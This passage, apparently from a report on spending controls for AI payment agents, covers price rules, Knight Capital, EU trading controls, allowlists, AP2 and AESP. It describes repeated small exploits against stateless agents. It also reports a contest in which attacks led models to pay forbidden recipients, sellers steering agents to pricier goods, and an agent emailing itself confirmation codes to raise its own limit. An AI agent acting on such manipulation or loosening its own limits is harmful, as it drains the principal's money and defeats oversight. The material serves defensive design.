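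Restarting the agent doesn't help the exploiter if the new session holds whatever the old one held, because an agent that starts with B still can't swap it for A under the one-way rule. But if each new copy starts with its own A, the rule allows a loss of $2 per copy. That comes to $40 for 20 copies, or $2,000 a day if the principal's software supplies 1,000 new A's a day. The principal would at least accumulate 1,000 B's a day, which someone might notice. The price-list rule allows no loss in listed value, so new copies don't give the exploiter a new allowance.

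Revising the price list is more dangerous, because the values no longer cancel. Suppose the list values C at $51 and A at $50 when the agent pays $1 for C. The next list values C at $50 and B at $51, and the one after that values B at $50 and A at $51. The agent can pay $1 under each list and end up with A again, $3 poorer. Between revisions, however, no trade can reduce the agent's cash plus the listed value of its goods. For an agent that holds one item at a time,

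loss ≤ number of revisions × largest fall in the listed value of the item held

If the list changes once a day and no value falls by more than $1, the loss is at most $1 a day. If it changes every 30 seconds, the maximum loss is $2,880 a day, so the list provides no protection in the worst case. An exploiter has to know which values are about to fall, so the principal shouldn't announce revisions in advance. The one-way rule doesn't depend on prices, but changing the order from A, C, B to B, A, C has a similar effect because an agent with B can then go back to A.

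An exploiter may also find items that are already mispriced. If the headphones are now worth $110 but their listed value is still $130, a seller can charge $130 for them repeatedly. Each purchase passes the check, and the principal loses $20. This can happen even if the list is right on average, because an exploiter offers only the items whose listed values are too high. With the token bucket above, the loss could reach $5,000 a day. Limiting how many of each item the agent may buy would help more than making the whole list slightly more accurate. The one-way rule also allows these purchases, because it doesn't check prices.

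These rules can also stop honest customers from returning things. Suppose an agent buys $130 shoes that don't fit. A buy-only agent can't return them, because the one-way rule treats a return as a sale. The price-list rule permits a full refund but blocks one that deducts a $10 restocking fee, even though $120 is worth more to the principal than the shoes.

Both rules could safely make an exception for cancelling a recorded purchase if the seller takes back the same item and returns the whole payment. The agent then has what it had before, so an exploiter gains nothing by repeating the trade. An exception for partial refunds would be riskier, because a seller could persuade the agent to buy and return the same shoes all day and keep $10 of the payment each time. Such returns need their own limit or a person's approval.

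### What Knight Capital's router lacked

Securities firms had to deal with programs that repeated trades long before AI agents could make payments. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because its order router no longer counted completed trades. The SEC found that the router also lacked a check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones, which would have shown that it was sending millions of orders to fill 212 customer orders. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally.

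Knight had automatic stops elsewhere. In October 2011, one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million after it continued to quote prices based on test data. Knight then changed the quoting system to stop after a single trade. Another group's software shut down certain strategies when their losses exceeded a limit. The SEC criticised Knight for responding to earlier incidents by preventing only the exact problem that had occurred. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

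A limit on the number of trades per customer order would probably have prevented most of the loss. The router made about 18,900 trades for each of the 212 orders. If it had stopped at 100 trades per order, it would have made 21,200 trades and, at the average loss of $115 a trade, lost about $2.4 million. A limit on the router's total trades would have been harder to set, because the router normally handled about 1% of all trading in listed American shares.

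Human monitoring did not make up for the missing controls. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old code. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. After the market opened, Knight tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

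For an AI agent without memory, the Knight case is good evidence that people watching a runaway program may respond too late or make things worse. It is weaker evidence about deliberate exploitation, because nobody tricked the router into trading. The trades also didn't form a cycle that returned Knight to its starting position, and they were large enough to move market prices, which an agent making 120 small swaps an hour would not do. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

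Unlike a software fault, an exploiter would also adapt to a limit. If the limit were 100 trades per order, an exploiter could stop at 99 and start on another order. A limit designed to catch accidents therefore restricts how much an exploiter can take, but it may not trigger an alarm.

### The European rules on algorithmic trading

Article 15 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before they reach the market. Its main controls resemble the limits placed on AI agents.

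| Control | What it does | Closest limit on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside set price limits, both singly and over a period | Price-list rule |
| Maximum order value and volume | Stops unusually large orders | Per-transaction cap |
| Maximum message limit | Prevents the firm from sending too many orders, changes and cancellations | Rate limit |
| Repeated execution throttle | Turns the trading system off after a set number of repeated executions | Rate limit that a person has to reset |

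The throttle is the most relevant to a stateless agent. Once it turns the system off, only a designated member of staff can turn it on again. If the throttle in the running example allowed 30 swaps, the exploiter would take $30 and then get nothing until someone restarted the agent. With a token bucket, which keeps refilling, the exploiter could take about $240 a day indefinitely. But if someone restarts the agent every morning without asking why it stopped, the exploiter can take another $30 each time.

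Article 15 also lets a firm submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the request, and a designated person must authorise it.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) said in February 2026 that it still expects firms to use all of these controls, unless they can justify leaving one out. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) is not binding, but it explains how supervisors should interpret the rules. It distinguishes hard blocks, which traders can't override, from soft blocks, which warn them as they approach a limit. Traders mustn't be able to avoid a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones. When software does split an order, ESMA expects the firm to check the cumulative total as well as each piece, partly to catch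 loops in the algorithm like the one in Knight's router.

ESMA also asks firms to consider the risks of trading signals from generative AI and other advanced systems when setting these controls. The controls don't depend on how the software reached its decision, so they can apply to an AI agent as easily as to older trading programs.

Counting repetitions is hard because the firm has to decide which trades belong to the same strategy. ESMA reports that firms may treat trading in many instruments and markets as one strategy, or claim to have thousands. If each of a thousand strategies has its own limit of 30 repetitions, the firm can make 30,000 trades before it has to turn all of them off. An agent's throttle has the same problem if it treats a reworded offer as a new kind of trade. Counting every paid swap avoids this, but the throttle will also stop an agent that has many legitimate trades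 to make.

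## Allowlists of approved payees and sellers

An allowlist restricts the agent to named payees, sellers, contracts or assets, and the policy engine refuses everything else. Caps, rate limits and trade rules, by contrast, work the same way whoever the agent is dealing with. An allowlist prevents any loss to an exploiter who isn't on it, but it gives no protection against one who is.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a payment that an allowlist of approved recipients could have blocked. A stranger asked an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320 in cryptocurrency, and the agent sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. A per-transaction cap of $1,000 would also have blocked that payment, but unlike an allowlist, it would have let through 1,400 separate gifts of $320, which add up to about the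 same amount.

### What each list identifies

| Allowlist | What an entry identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The account or business that receives the money | What the agent gets in return |
| Seller | The business whose offer the agent accepts | The price and quality of the goods |
| Seller category | A type of business | Which business of that type |
| Contract | A program at a blockchain address | Whether the program stays the same |
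| Asset | An item or currency the agent may acquire | Who sells it, and for how much |

The payee and the seller are often the same business, but they can differ when a marketplace collects money for the shops on it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, therefore has a separate list for each. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also describes a list of acceptable items. In its example, the agent must buy one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one pair of socks, so a checkout with both colors of shoe fails.

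In AP2, a merchant has an identifier, a name and, optionally, a website. A policy engine should match on the identifier, because another business can use a similar name.

On a blockchain, a list may also need to name the functions the agent can call. For example, a currency's contract may have one function that sends money and another that lets someone else withdraw it later. *AESP* checks the address, the blockchain and the method separately.

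The broadest allowlists permit whole categories of sellers. Businesses that accept cards have a four-digit merchant category code. According to the US government's purchase card guidance, *14-6. Merchant Authorization Controls (MAC)*, the merchant's bank assigns the code, which reflects the merchant's primary business. Fiserv's *Merchants Category Codes* notes that banks can categorize merchants differently. A principal who permits electronics shops therefore allows many sellers that nobody has examined, and may block a supermarket that sells headphones.

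An empty allowlist blocks everything in some systems and removes the restriction in others. In AP2, a merchant list with no entries blocks every purchase. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorizing agents' actions, an empty list of web addresses blocks every address. But *AESP* applies its list of methods only if the list has entries, so a principal who deletes the last entry removes the restriction. Omitting the list can also remove the restriction. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, found that one of AP2's two sample shopping agents sets no constraints, which leaves the software with nothing to enforce.

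### An exploiter off the list and on it

If the exploiter in the running example isn't on the payee list, the engine blocks the first swap and the principal loses nothing. The result is the same with 20 copies of the agent or with a new session for every swap. Unlike a budget, a payee list needs no shared ledger, as long as every copy's payments go through an engine with the same list.

If the exploiter is on the list, the engine approves all 2,880 swaps and the principal loses $2,880 a day, so the principal still needs a budget or a trade restriction.

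An exploiter can also trade through a marketplace that is on the list. The engine records a payment to an approved marketplace, whichever shop made the offer. If the marketplace keeps 10% of each payment, the exploiter makes $2,592 a day instead of $2,880, but the principal loses the same amount.

Commission can make some exploitation unprofitable. If the marketplace records each swap as a $51 purchase and a $50 sale, its commission on the purchase is $5.10, which is more than the exploiter's $1 profit. But commission does little to discourage overcharging. A shop that sells $130 headphones for $147 pays an extra $1.70 in commission and keeps the other $15.30. A principal can guard against this by approving individual shops, if the marketplace's data shows the engine which shop is selling.

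An asset list works differently because it applies to every seller. Suppose the list in the running example contains A and C but not B. The agent pays $1 for C, and the engine then refuses the swap for B. Since the agent prefers C to A, it has no reason to go back, and the loss stops at $1. The agent has to acquire every item to complete the cycle, so leaving any one of them off the list breaks it, while a list with all three has no effect.

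### The APort Vault test

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested recipient lists on 4,371 attacks that people wrote for a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool. Participants chatted with a simulated bank's payment agent and tried to make it send money to a recipient its policy didn't allow. Each attack targeted one of five policy levels.

| Level | Approved recipients | Largest payment | Evaluations in which the model alone requested a payment |
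|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | $50,000 | 10.9% |
| 2 | Three | $2,500 | 3.0% |
| 3 | One | $500 | 0.1% |
| 4 | One | $1,000 | 79.4% |
| 5 | None | No payments allowed | 25.3% |

Uchibeke replayed the attacks on 14 models from eight companies, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model received only the attacker's last message in some runs and the whole series of messages in others. In one condition, the bank carried out every transfer the model requested. In the other, a deterministic program first compared each request with the level's policy. Uchibeke completed 225,964 evaluations, each replaying one attack on one model.

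The request rates don't show which policy makes models easiest to fool, because the attacks and instructions also differed between levels. At Level 4, the agent was instructed to process documented payments to the approved recipient, so a high rate is unsurprising. At Level 5, it was instructed to call the transfer tool and told that a guard would intercept the call. Level 1 permitted payments to anyone. Only Levels 2 to 4 really test the allowlist, because they allow some recipients and forbid others.

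At those levels, the models sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 evaluations without the check and in none of 69,297 with it. Uchibeke also compared 68,970 pairs of evaluations with the same model, attack and form of replay, and found 105 forbidden transfers without the check and none with it. The check still allowed 25,453 of the 25,640 transfers that the models requested. It refused 148 because the recipient was forbidden and the other 39 for reasons such as an invalid amount.

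The 69,297 evaluations are not independent, since many of them replay attacks from the same participant's session. Uchibeke therefore calculated an upper bound from the 790 sessions behind them:

upper bound = 3 ÷ 790 = 0.38% per session

The check had no failures in 790 sessions, which gives roughly 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than 0.38%, at least against attackers like these. At a rate of 0.38%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in that many sessions.

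A zero is expected because the program compares each recipient with a list, and an attacker's persuasiveness doesn't affect that comparison. The test mainly confirms that the program worked and that none of these attacks got around it. At Level 5, the program blocked all 9,385 requested transfers, but the policy at that level permits no payments, so the program didn't have to distinguish allowed transfers from forbidden ones.

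The failures without the check are better evidence of the risk to a stateless agent. On average, one attempt in about 550 succeeded, so an exploiter making 120 attempts an hour would succeed about every four and a half hours. A skilled exploiter would probably succeed much more often, since all 140 forbidden transfers came from attacks written in 24 of the 790 sessions. One session accounted for 67 of the transfers, and ten accounted for 90%.

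Changing models would have stopped many of the individual attacks, since none worked on more than five of the 14 models. Five models never paid a forbidden recipient at Levels 2 to 4. That is encouraging, but attackers may not have tried as hard at those levels as someone who could empty a real account, because the contest's prizes were small and $5,000 of the $6,500 total was for Level 5.

Uchibeke founded the company that makes the check, and designed, ran and analyzed the test. This creates a risk of bias, but the risk is reduced because the main result comes from recorded transfers rather than anyone's judgement, and because Uchibeke released the data and analysis script. The bank was a simulation with a single payment tool. At Level 4, the test version of the check required a code that the company's published policy doesn't enforce.

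The study included no ordinary customers with harmless requests, so it gives no rate of wrongful refusal, and the share of transfers the check allowed (99.3%) doesn't measure its accuracy.

### Payments to approved parties

In 25,370 of the evaluations with the check, the agent paid an approved recipient in response to an adversarial prompt. Nearly all of these, 24,814, were at Level 4. When the models received only the last message and there was no check, all 14 paid the approved recipient on 809 of the 1,293 Level 4 attacks.

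Uchibeke did not judge whether these payments were legitimate. It would be wrong to count them all as successful attacks, because the Level 4 instructions authorized documented payments to that recipient. But they cannot all be assumed legitimate, because the people who wrote the prompts were trying to manipulate the agent and may have given false reasons for a payment. The allowlist restricts who the agent can pay, but does not check whether a payment to an approved recipient is justified.

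The approved recipient at Level 4 of the contest was an address belonging to the bank, so the attackers gained nothing from those payments. In a market, an approved seller may be the one sending messages to the agent. A seller who sent 120 requests an hour and got the Level 4 response rate would receive about 95 payments an hour. That rate wouldn't carry over to an agent with different instructions, but a recipient list wouldn't reduce it.

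Louck and colleagues found a similar division in tests of shopping agents. Using recorded attacks on 27 models, they checked what AP2's payee list would have stopped. It rejected all 634 payments that the attacks had redirected to another account. They also examined 68 purchases in which a seller's listing had steered the agent towards a more expensive product. For these they used stricter checks, which verified that the payment went to the displayed seller and that the goods and prices matched the listing. The checks rejected none of the 68, because the agent had bought a real product at its displayed price. Louck and colleagues note that the records don't show whether that price was fair.

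A price limit can help where the list doesn't. In a related test, a limit set close to the requested price blocked all 567 purchases of a more expensive product that the seller had promoted. But the principal has to know roughly what the item should cost. For users who haven't set a budget, Louck and colleagues suggest that the agent must ask before it buys the more expensive of two suitable products. This rule flagged all 68 purchases, but it wouldn't flag an overpriced product that was the cheapest match. It also relies on the user to read the question before approving.

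An approved seller may also deliver something other than what the agent paid for. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) lists this as a weakness of x402, a protocol that agents use to pay for online services. The seller can do this because the payment authorization isn't tied to the particular thing the agent requested.

Organizations had this problem with human buyers long before AI agents. The glossary for GSA SmartPay, the US government's charge card program, defines abuse to include buying authorized items at excessive prices or in excessive quantities.

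### Keeping the list up to date

For some services, the allowlist is the main protection. A bridge, for example, takes cryptocurrency on one blockchain and releases it on another. On the first blockchain, a deposit into a real bridge looks like theft, because money leaves the wallet and nothing comes back. Ghosh found that two Claude models proposed deposits into a fake bridge. The system's value check would also refuse a deposit into a real bridge unless the principal had approved that bridge in advance. The agent's ability to use real bridges and avoid fake ones therefore depends on how carefully someone compiled the list.

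A business can change after it is approved. A shop may get a new owner but keep its name and bank account, so its allowlist entry still matches. Some blockchain contracts let their owner replace the program without changing the address. The static allowlist Ghosh used for comparison stopped an attack of this kind only because the contract wasn't on the list. A policy engine could store a fingerprint of the approved program and refuse to trade if the program changes, but the owner might still replace it between the check and the trade.

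Expiry dates limit how long an outdated entry can do harm. AP2 recommends giving an agent's authorization the shortest lifetime that lets it finish the task, and its example authorization lasts an hour. This works well for a single purchase, but if an agent buys supplies every day, somebody would have to keep renewing the list and might start doing so without reading it.

An approved seller can also change its terms. Suppose the principal approves a shop that charges $130 for headphones, and the shop later raises the price to $147. The shop remains on the allowlist, and a stateless agent won't remember the old price. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests how well merchants' websites work for agents, notes that the agent may hold the only record of the terms displayed when it decided to buy. If the agent discards that record at the end of the session, the principal may be unable to prove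 what the seller offered.

Louck and colleagues propose storing each product's identifier, price and currency when the agent sees the listing, and comparing them with the final bill. This would catch a seller that displays $130 and charges $147, but the principal would also need a record of earlier prices or a price list to catch one that displays $147 from the start.

Allowlists also shut out honest newcomers. Ghosh's static allowlist blocked harmless trades because they went through an unlisted pool. An allowlist of shops would likewise block a purchase from a new shop selling the $130 headphones for $115. A short list can even encourage overcharging. If only one approved shop sells headphones, it can raise its price without losing the agent's business to a competitor.

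One solution is to let a person approve individual purchases from new sellers. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a company whose agent can pay a routine $3,800 invoice from an established vendor by itself. To pay a new vendor $50,000, the agent can only propose the payment to an employee named Jane. Her approval covers that one payment and leaves the agent's standing permissions unchanged. The company can therefore try a new vendor without giving it lasting access to the agent, but somebody has to be available to decide.

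### Who may add a name

As with a spending limit, the agent must not be able to change its own allowlist. *aiAuthZ* keeps the rules and keys on a separate computer, where a compromised agent can't rewrite them. *AESP* requires a person to approve any change that broadens an agent's permissions.

Sellers should not be able to change the allowlist. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, recommends that agents accept a merchant's text as information about a price or fee, but not as a reason to raise a spending limit or remove a restriction. Otherwise, a seller could get the agent to add a new account to the allowlist by saying that payment has to go there.

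Software that builds an allowlist from a conversation needs to distinguish the user's words from everyone else's. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which permissions based on a model's summary of the conversation admitted an account the user had never given in 91% of cases, while permissions based on the user's own words never did. A stateless agent is especially prone to this mistake if it receives only a summary of earlier sessions.

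Adding a seller can also raise the total that the agent may spend, if each seller has a separate budget of $100 a day. Replacing a seller has a similar effect if the agent has already spent the old one's $100, because the new one starts with a full budget. The payment company Dakota therefore lets a customer add a payee only if the rule also has an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments, and it treats a replacement as an addition. Customers can always remove a payee, since this can only reduce what the agent may spend.

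## How wallets, card networks and providers enforce limits

A spending limit protects the principal only if a program checks it before the money moves and can refuse the payment. Several companies may handle one payment, and each sees different facts about it.

### From tool call to settlement

Suppose an agent decides to pay $147 for a pair of headphones. The request can fail at any of these steps:

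1. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the seller and the amount. The tool's own code may refuse it.
2. The wallet's policy engine compares the request with the principal's limits.
3. If the engine can't approve the request by itself, it may ask the principal.
4. The wallet signs the payment or releases card details for it.
5. The seller and its payment processor check that the payment matches the order.
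6. The payment settles, which means that the seller gets the money. A bank can decline a card payment before this happens, and a blockchain rejects a transfer larger than the balance.

*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, groups the work into four stages: discovery, authorization, execution and accounting. Spending limits belong to authorization. Accounting comes after the payment, so it can reveal that funds were drained but can't reverse the loss.

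A wallet loses control of a blockchain payment once it has signed it. In *AESP*, the owner can freeze an agent at any time, after which the wallet signs nothing more for it. But a freeze doesn't recall a transaction that has already left the wallet, or cancel permission the agent has given someone else to withdraw money.

### The eight checks in AESP

*AESP* puts the policy engine and the signing keys in a separate process that the agent can't enter. The engine reads the recipient and the amount from the transaction it is about to sign, not from the agent's description, so the agent can't pass off a $500 payment as a $5 one. If the engine can't read a transaction, it refers the decision to the owner.

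The engine then runs eight checks in a fixed order. The table applies the sample test policy from *AESP* to the $1 swaps in the running example, treating the policy's units as dollars.

| Check | Sample policy | Result for a $1 swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amount | At most $100 | Passes |
| 2. Time of day | 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. | Passes for 12 hours a day |
| 3. Recipient | Ten approved addresses | Passes only if the exploiter is on the list |
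| 4. Blockchain | Three approved | Passes |
| 5. Method | Four approved | Passes |
| 6. First payment | Owner must review it | Fails until the owner has approved one payment |
| 7. Remaining balance | At least $10 | Passes until the wallet is nearly empty |
| 8. Budgets | $500 a day, $2,000 a week, $5,000 a month | Passes 500 times a day |

An exploiter on the list who starts at 9 a.m. uses up the daily budget by 1:10 p.m. and can take $5,000 in a month. Without the budgets, the other seven checks would let the exploiter take $43,200 in 30 days if the wallet held that much.

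The sixth check applies only to the agent's first successful payment under a policy, not to its first payment to each recipient. If the owner approves a purchase from an honest shop on Monday, an exploiter on the same list can start taking payments on Tuesday without a review. None of the eight checks counts transactions, so there is no rate limit. *AESP* acknowledges that an attacker could spend the whole daily budget within seconds of 9 a.m.

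Because the budget check comes last, the engine has no reservation to undo when a request fails an earlier check.

When no policy allows a request, the engine sends it to the owner, who has 30 minutes to approve, reject or modify it. An attacker can exploit this by causing so many requests that the owner stops reading them. *AESP* gives the example of 50 requests in 30 minutes but sets no limit on the number of requests.

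*AESP* describes a planned test with 1,000 unauthorized requests and 500 legitimate ones, but reports no results yet. The goal is to automatically block at least 90% of the unauthorized requests while blocking or referring to the owner at most 5% of the legitimate ones. About 50 of the unauthorized requests would each pass all eight checks and cause harm only in combination. These most resemble repeated small exploitation, but the system could miss all 50 and still meet the goal.

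### Stablecoin wallets

Circle issues USDC, a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency whose issuer tries to keep its value fixed) pegged to the dollar. Its wallets for agents can cap spending per transaction, day, week and month. If the owner sets no limit, the wallet can send 100 USDC a month. When two limits apply to the same payment, Circle applies the stricter one, which is safer than applying the loosest, as *AESP* does.

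On many blockchains, an agent can approve another address to withdraw up to a certain amount later. Circle counts the full amount toward its limits when the agent grants the approval, but the later withdrawal doesn't have to go through Circle, and new limits don't cancel old approvals. If the agent approves $80 for an exploiter on Monday and the owner blocks that address on Tuesday, the exploiter can still withdraw the $80 on Wednesday unless someone cancels the approval.

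Fireblocks, which holds cryptocurrency for companies, keeps the keys and signs payments at the agent's request. It sets spending limits in its policy rules, which still apply if an attacker takes over the computer running the agent. The code of its payment agent has no spending limit. The agent can check that the account holds enough money before it pays, but Fireblocks warns that this isn't a limit, because an agent with a funded account will pay whatever price the seller quotes.

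The account balance is a hard limit on losses. An agent whose account holds $100 can't lose more than $100, even if 20 copies try to spend it at the same moment, because the blockchain rejects transfers that the balance can't cover. If the company refills the account on a schedule, however, each refill adds to the total the agent can lose. Fireblocks recommends pairing regular top-ups with an hourly or daily spending cap.

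### Card networks

Card networks can give an agent a token, a substitute for the card number that works only under certain conditions. Zhang and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay as such a system. They consider it a poor fit for frequent small payments because the network authorizes each purchase separately. This requirement might discourage the $1 swaps in the running example, but not the sale of overpriced headphones.

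Even when each purchase is authorized separately, the card issuer can enforce a budget by keeping a running total, as Stripe does for its agent cards.

Visa and Mastercard are also working on common standards. Members from the two companies chair a payments working group at the FIDO Alliance, an industry association, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that the group began in April 2026 with two contributions, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent.

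### Signed mandates

AP2 puts the limits in a mandate, a signed digital document. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user signs an open mandate containing the limits before leaving the agent to work alone. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase. Other companies then check the closed mandate against the open one.

Each stage has two documents. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the wallet or bank that supplies the payment details, and sometimes to the card network. It can restrict the payees, the amount of each payment, the total, the frequency and number of payments, and the dates, according to AP2's *Payment Mandate*.

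AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably stop attackers from planting instructions in what an agent reads, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary, predictable code to do the checking. It guarantees only that the limits will bound the damage from bad purchases.

A limit in a mandate works only if the company checking the mandate enforces it. Enforcing a total requires a running record of past payments, which some software doesn't yet keep. Farigate's *What your agent platform must present*, the documentation for a small company's mandate checker, explains that the checker records AP2's budget and frequency limits as evidence but doesn't enforce them. An agent whose mandate has a signed $100 budget could spend $500 through such a checker, as long as each payment complied with the other limits.

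Each total also covers only one mandate, so a user who signs several mandates gives the agent several budgets.

The documentation makes it easy to confuse units. Payments are in cents, so 27999 means $279.99, and the per-payment range is also defined in whole cents. But the example range runs from 10.00 to 100.50, and the budget has no stated unit. If one company writes a $100 budget as 10000 cents and another reads the figure as dollars, the agent gets a $10,000 budget.

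AP2 is an optional extension in the August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online shopping by agents. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the extension takes effect only if the merchant and the agent's platform both support it.

### Spend limits on model APIs

Companies that sell access to models through an API, an interface for other programs, can limit a customer's use or spending. A spending limit caps the cost of running the agent but restricts its purchases only indirectly, because an agent that can't call its model can't request a payment. If each session in the running example costs one cent to run, a $10 limit allows 1,000 sessions and therefore a $1,000 loss.

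### Alerts and hard limits

A hard limit blocks spending that an alert would only report. If the principal in the running example relies on alerts and sleeps for eight hours, the exploiter takes $960 before anyone reads them. With a $100 hard limit and an alert at $80, the alert arrives after 40 minutes. The principal then has ten minutes to save the last $20, and loses at most $100 even without acting.

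Alerts are useful even with a hard limit because they show that something is using up the money. *AESP*'s review system sends notices when someone creates, approves, rejects, modifies or cancels a review request, or when one expires. It sends none for payments that pass all eight checks. After approving the first payment, the owner in the running example would get no notice until the 501st swap of the day exceeded the budget.

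A hard limit without an alert can also surprise an honest user. Dakota lets agents schedule payments and checks the budget on the day each payment is due. If the budget has run out by then, Dakota refuses the payment without any earlier warning. It therefore recommends that software check the remaining budget before scheduling a payment.

### What payment systems can see

A company can enforce a rule only if it has the facts that the rule refers to.

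| Who checks | What they can see | What they can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin wallet | Recipient, amount, currency, time, blockchain method | Caps, budgets, rate limits, allowlists |
| Payment companies under AP2 | Payee, amount, payment method, date, a code for the order | Caps, budgets, rate limits, payee lists |
| Merchant under AP2 | Items, quantities and prices in the order | Lists of acceptable items and merchants |
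| Marketplace or purchasing tool | Items and prices, plus earlier trades if it records them | The price-list rule and the one-way rule |

In the running example, a wallet or card network records a $1 payment to the same payee every 30 seconds. The payment data doesn't show that the agent has received C, B and then A again, because payments for three song downloads would look the same. It also doesn't show whether $147 is a fair price for the headphones.

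AP2 hides what the user buys from payment companies to protect the user's privacy. The payment mandate contains a hash of the order, a code calculated from its contents. Payment companies can use the hash to confirm that a payment belongs to a particular order, but not to work out what the order contains. AP2 also requires merchants to sign orders by a method that includes random data, so two orders for the same headphones have different hashes and payment companies can't use them to recognize a repeat purchase.

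The merchant does see the items, and AP2 makes the merchant responsible for checking them against the user's list. This can catch an agent's mistakes if the merchant is honest. It's little help against a merchant who exploits the agent, because that merchant also decides whether the trade is allowed.

An amount limit can replace a price list when the mandate covers only one purchase. AP2 lets the user link a payment mandate to a particular checkout mandate, so the user can authorize one pair of headphones for at most $135. The payment companies will then refuse a $147 payment without needing to know what the product is. This method doesn't work for a mandate that lets the agent buy many different products, because $135 might be too much for one and too little for another.

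For those purchases, a price list is probably best kept in the code that guards the agent's signing key. AP2 suggests that ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. This code can read the items and prices in the merchant's signed order and compare them with the principal's own list. With a record of what the agent has bought and given up, it could also stop the agent from buying back what it gave up.

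A marketplace could enforce the same rules for every seller on it, and it already knows which goods were sold. But a marketplace that earns commission on each sale has less reason than the principal to refuse a sale.

### Who can raise a limit

| System | How the owner confirms a change |
|---|---|
| *AESP* | Fingerprint or face scan for some changes, ordinary confirmation for others |
| Circle | One-time code sent by email |
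| Fireblocks | Two approvers (recommended) |
| AP2 | New mandate, which the user signs in a program that contains no language model |

*AESP* requires a fingerprint or face scan to increase a budget, expand the kinds of action an agent may take or clear an allowlist. The owner needs only ordinary confirmation to add an address, lower the minimum balance or turn off the review of first payments. Adding an address deserves more care, because an exploiter needs only one new address to start spending the existing budget.

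Circle's emailed code protects the owner only if the agent can't read the email. Many people would like an assistant that handles both shopping and email, and such an agent could request a higher limit and then confirm it. The owner should have the codes sent to an account the agent can't open.

Changing one of Circle's lists also takes two steps. The owner has to reset the rules on that blockchain and then enter the ones to keep. The old allowlist no longer applies between these steps, so it's safer to stop the agent first.

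Fireblocks advises companies to require two approvers for any change to a policy. An exploiter who persuaded an agent to request a higher limit would still need two people to approve it. Someone who shops for a household may not have a second approver, but a waiting period before an increase takes effect could serve a similar purpose.

### Bad purchases within the limits

Spending limits don't settle who pays when an agent stays within them but buys the wrong thing. Umoh's October 2026 report, *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, gives the example of a nonrefundable flight that is within budget but on the wrong date. Mastercard's technology chief, Ed McLaughlin, told her that the key is to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy. He also wants people to be able to refuse a purchase. Neither measure settles who bears the loss once the agent has bought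 the ticket. Bramwell (2026) calls the legal protections murky in *Can You Get Your Money Back*.

The records may not settle the question either. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it to find one for less than $30 but not to buy it. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (November 2026) raises the same problem for banks, which may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

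In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop standards for proving that a user had delegated authority to an agent. Fortune notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the agent's actions and to the retailer's and payment service's records.

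AP2 would provide much of that link, because its signed mandates and receipts can show what the user authorized and what the merchant sold. But it leaves others to resolve disputes and decide how long to keep the records. Unless a stateless agent's platform saves the checkout mandate, the merchant may hold the only copy.

Good records can also count against the principal. If an agent exceeds a signed $135 limit, the mandate is strong evidence for a refund. But if the principal signed a $150 limit and the agent paid $147 for $130 headphones, the mandate shows that the principal allowed the price. Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that authorization to spend is not authorization to judge. The distinction is sensible, but a principal who wants the $17 back would still need a rule or contract that recognizes it.

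A corporate card's spending limit covers only part of what a buyer has permission to do. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent accepts a cheaper quote from another supplier, the payment is within the card's limit but outside the approval. A payee list would stop this purchase.

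PYMNTS also reports that 57% of surveyed chief financial officers require two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments. In a separate study, 61% of firms reserved real-time identity checks for large or risky payments. Focusing checks on large payments is a reasonable defense against a single big fraud, but it protects less against repeated small exploitation, where no single payment looks worth checking.

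Disputes are a poor remedy for the same reason. Few people would spend ten minutes contesting a $1 charge, and the exploiter in the running example makes 20 more swaps in that time. Disputing a stablecoin payment may not even be possible, since Fireblocks warns that the transfers its agents authorize are irreversible.

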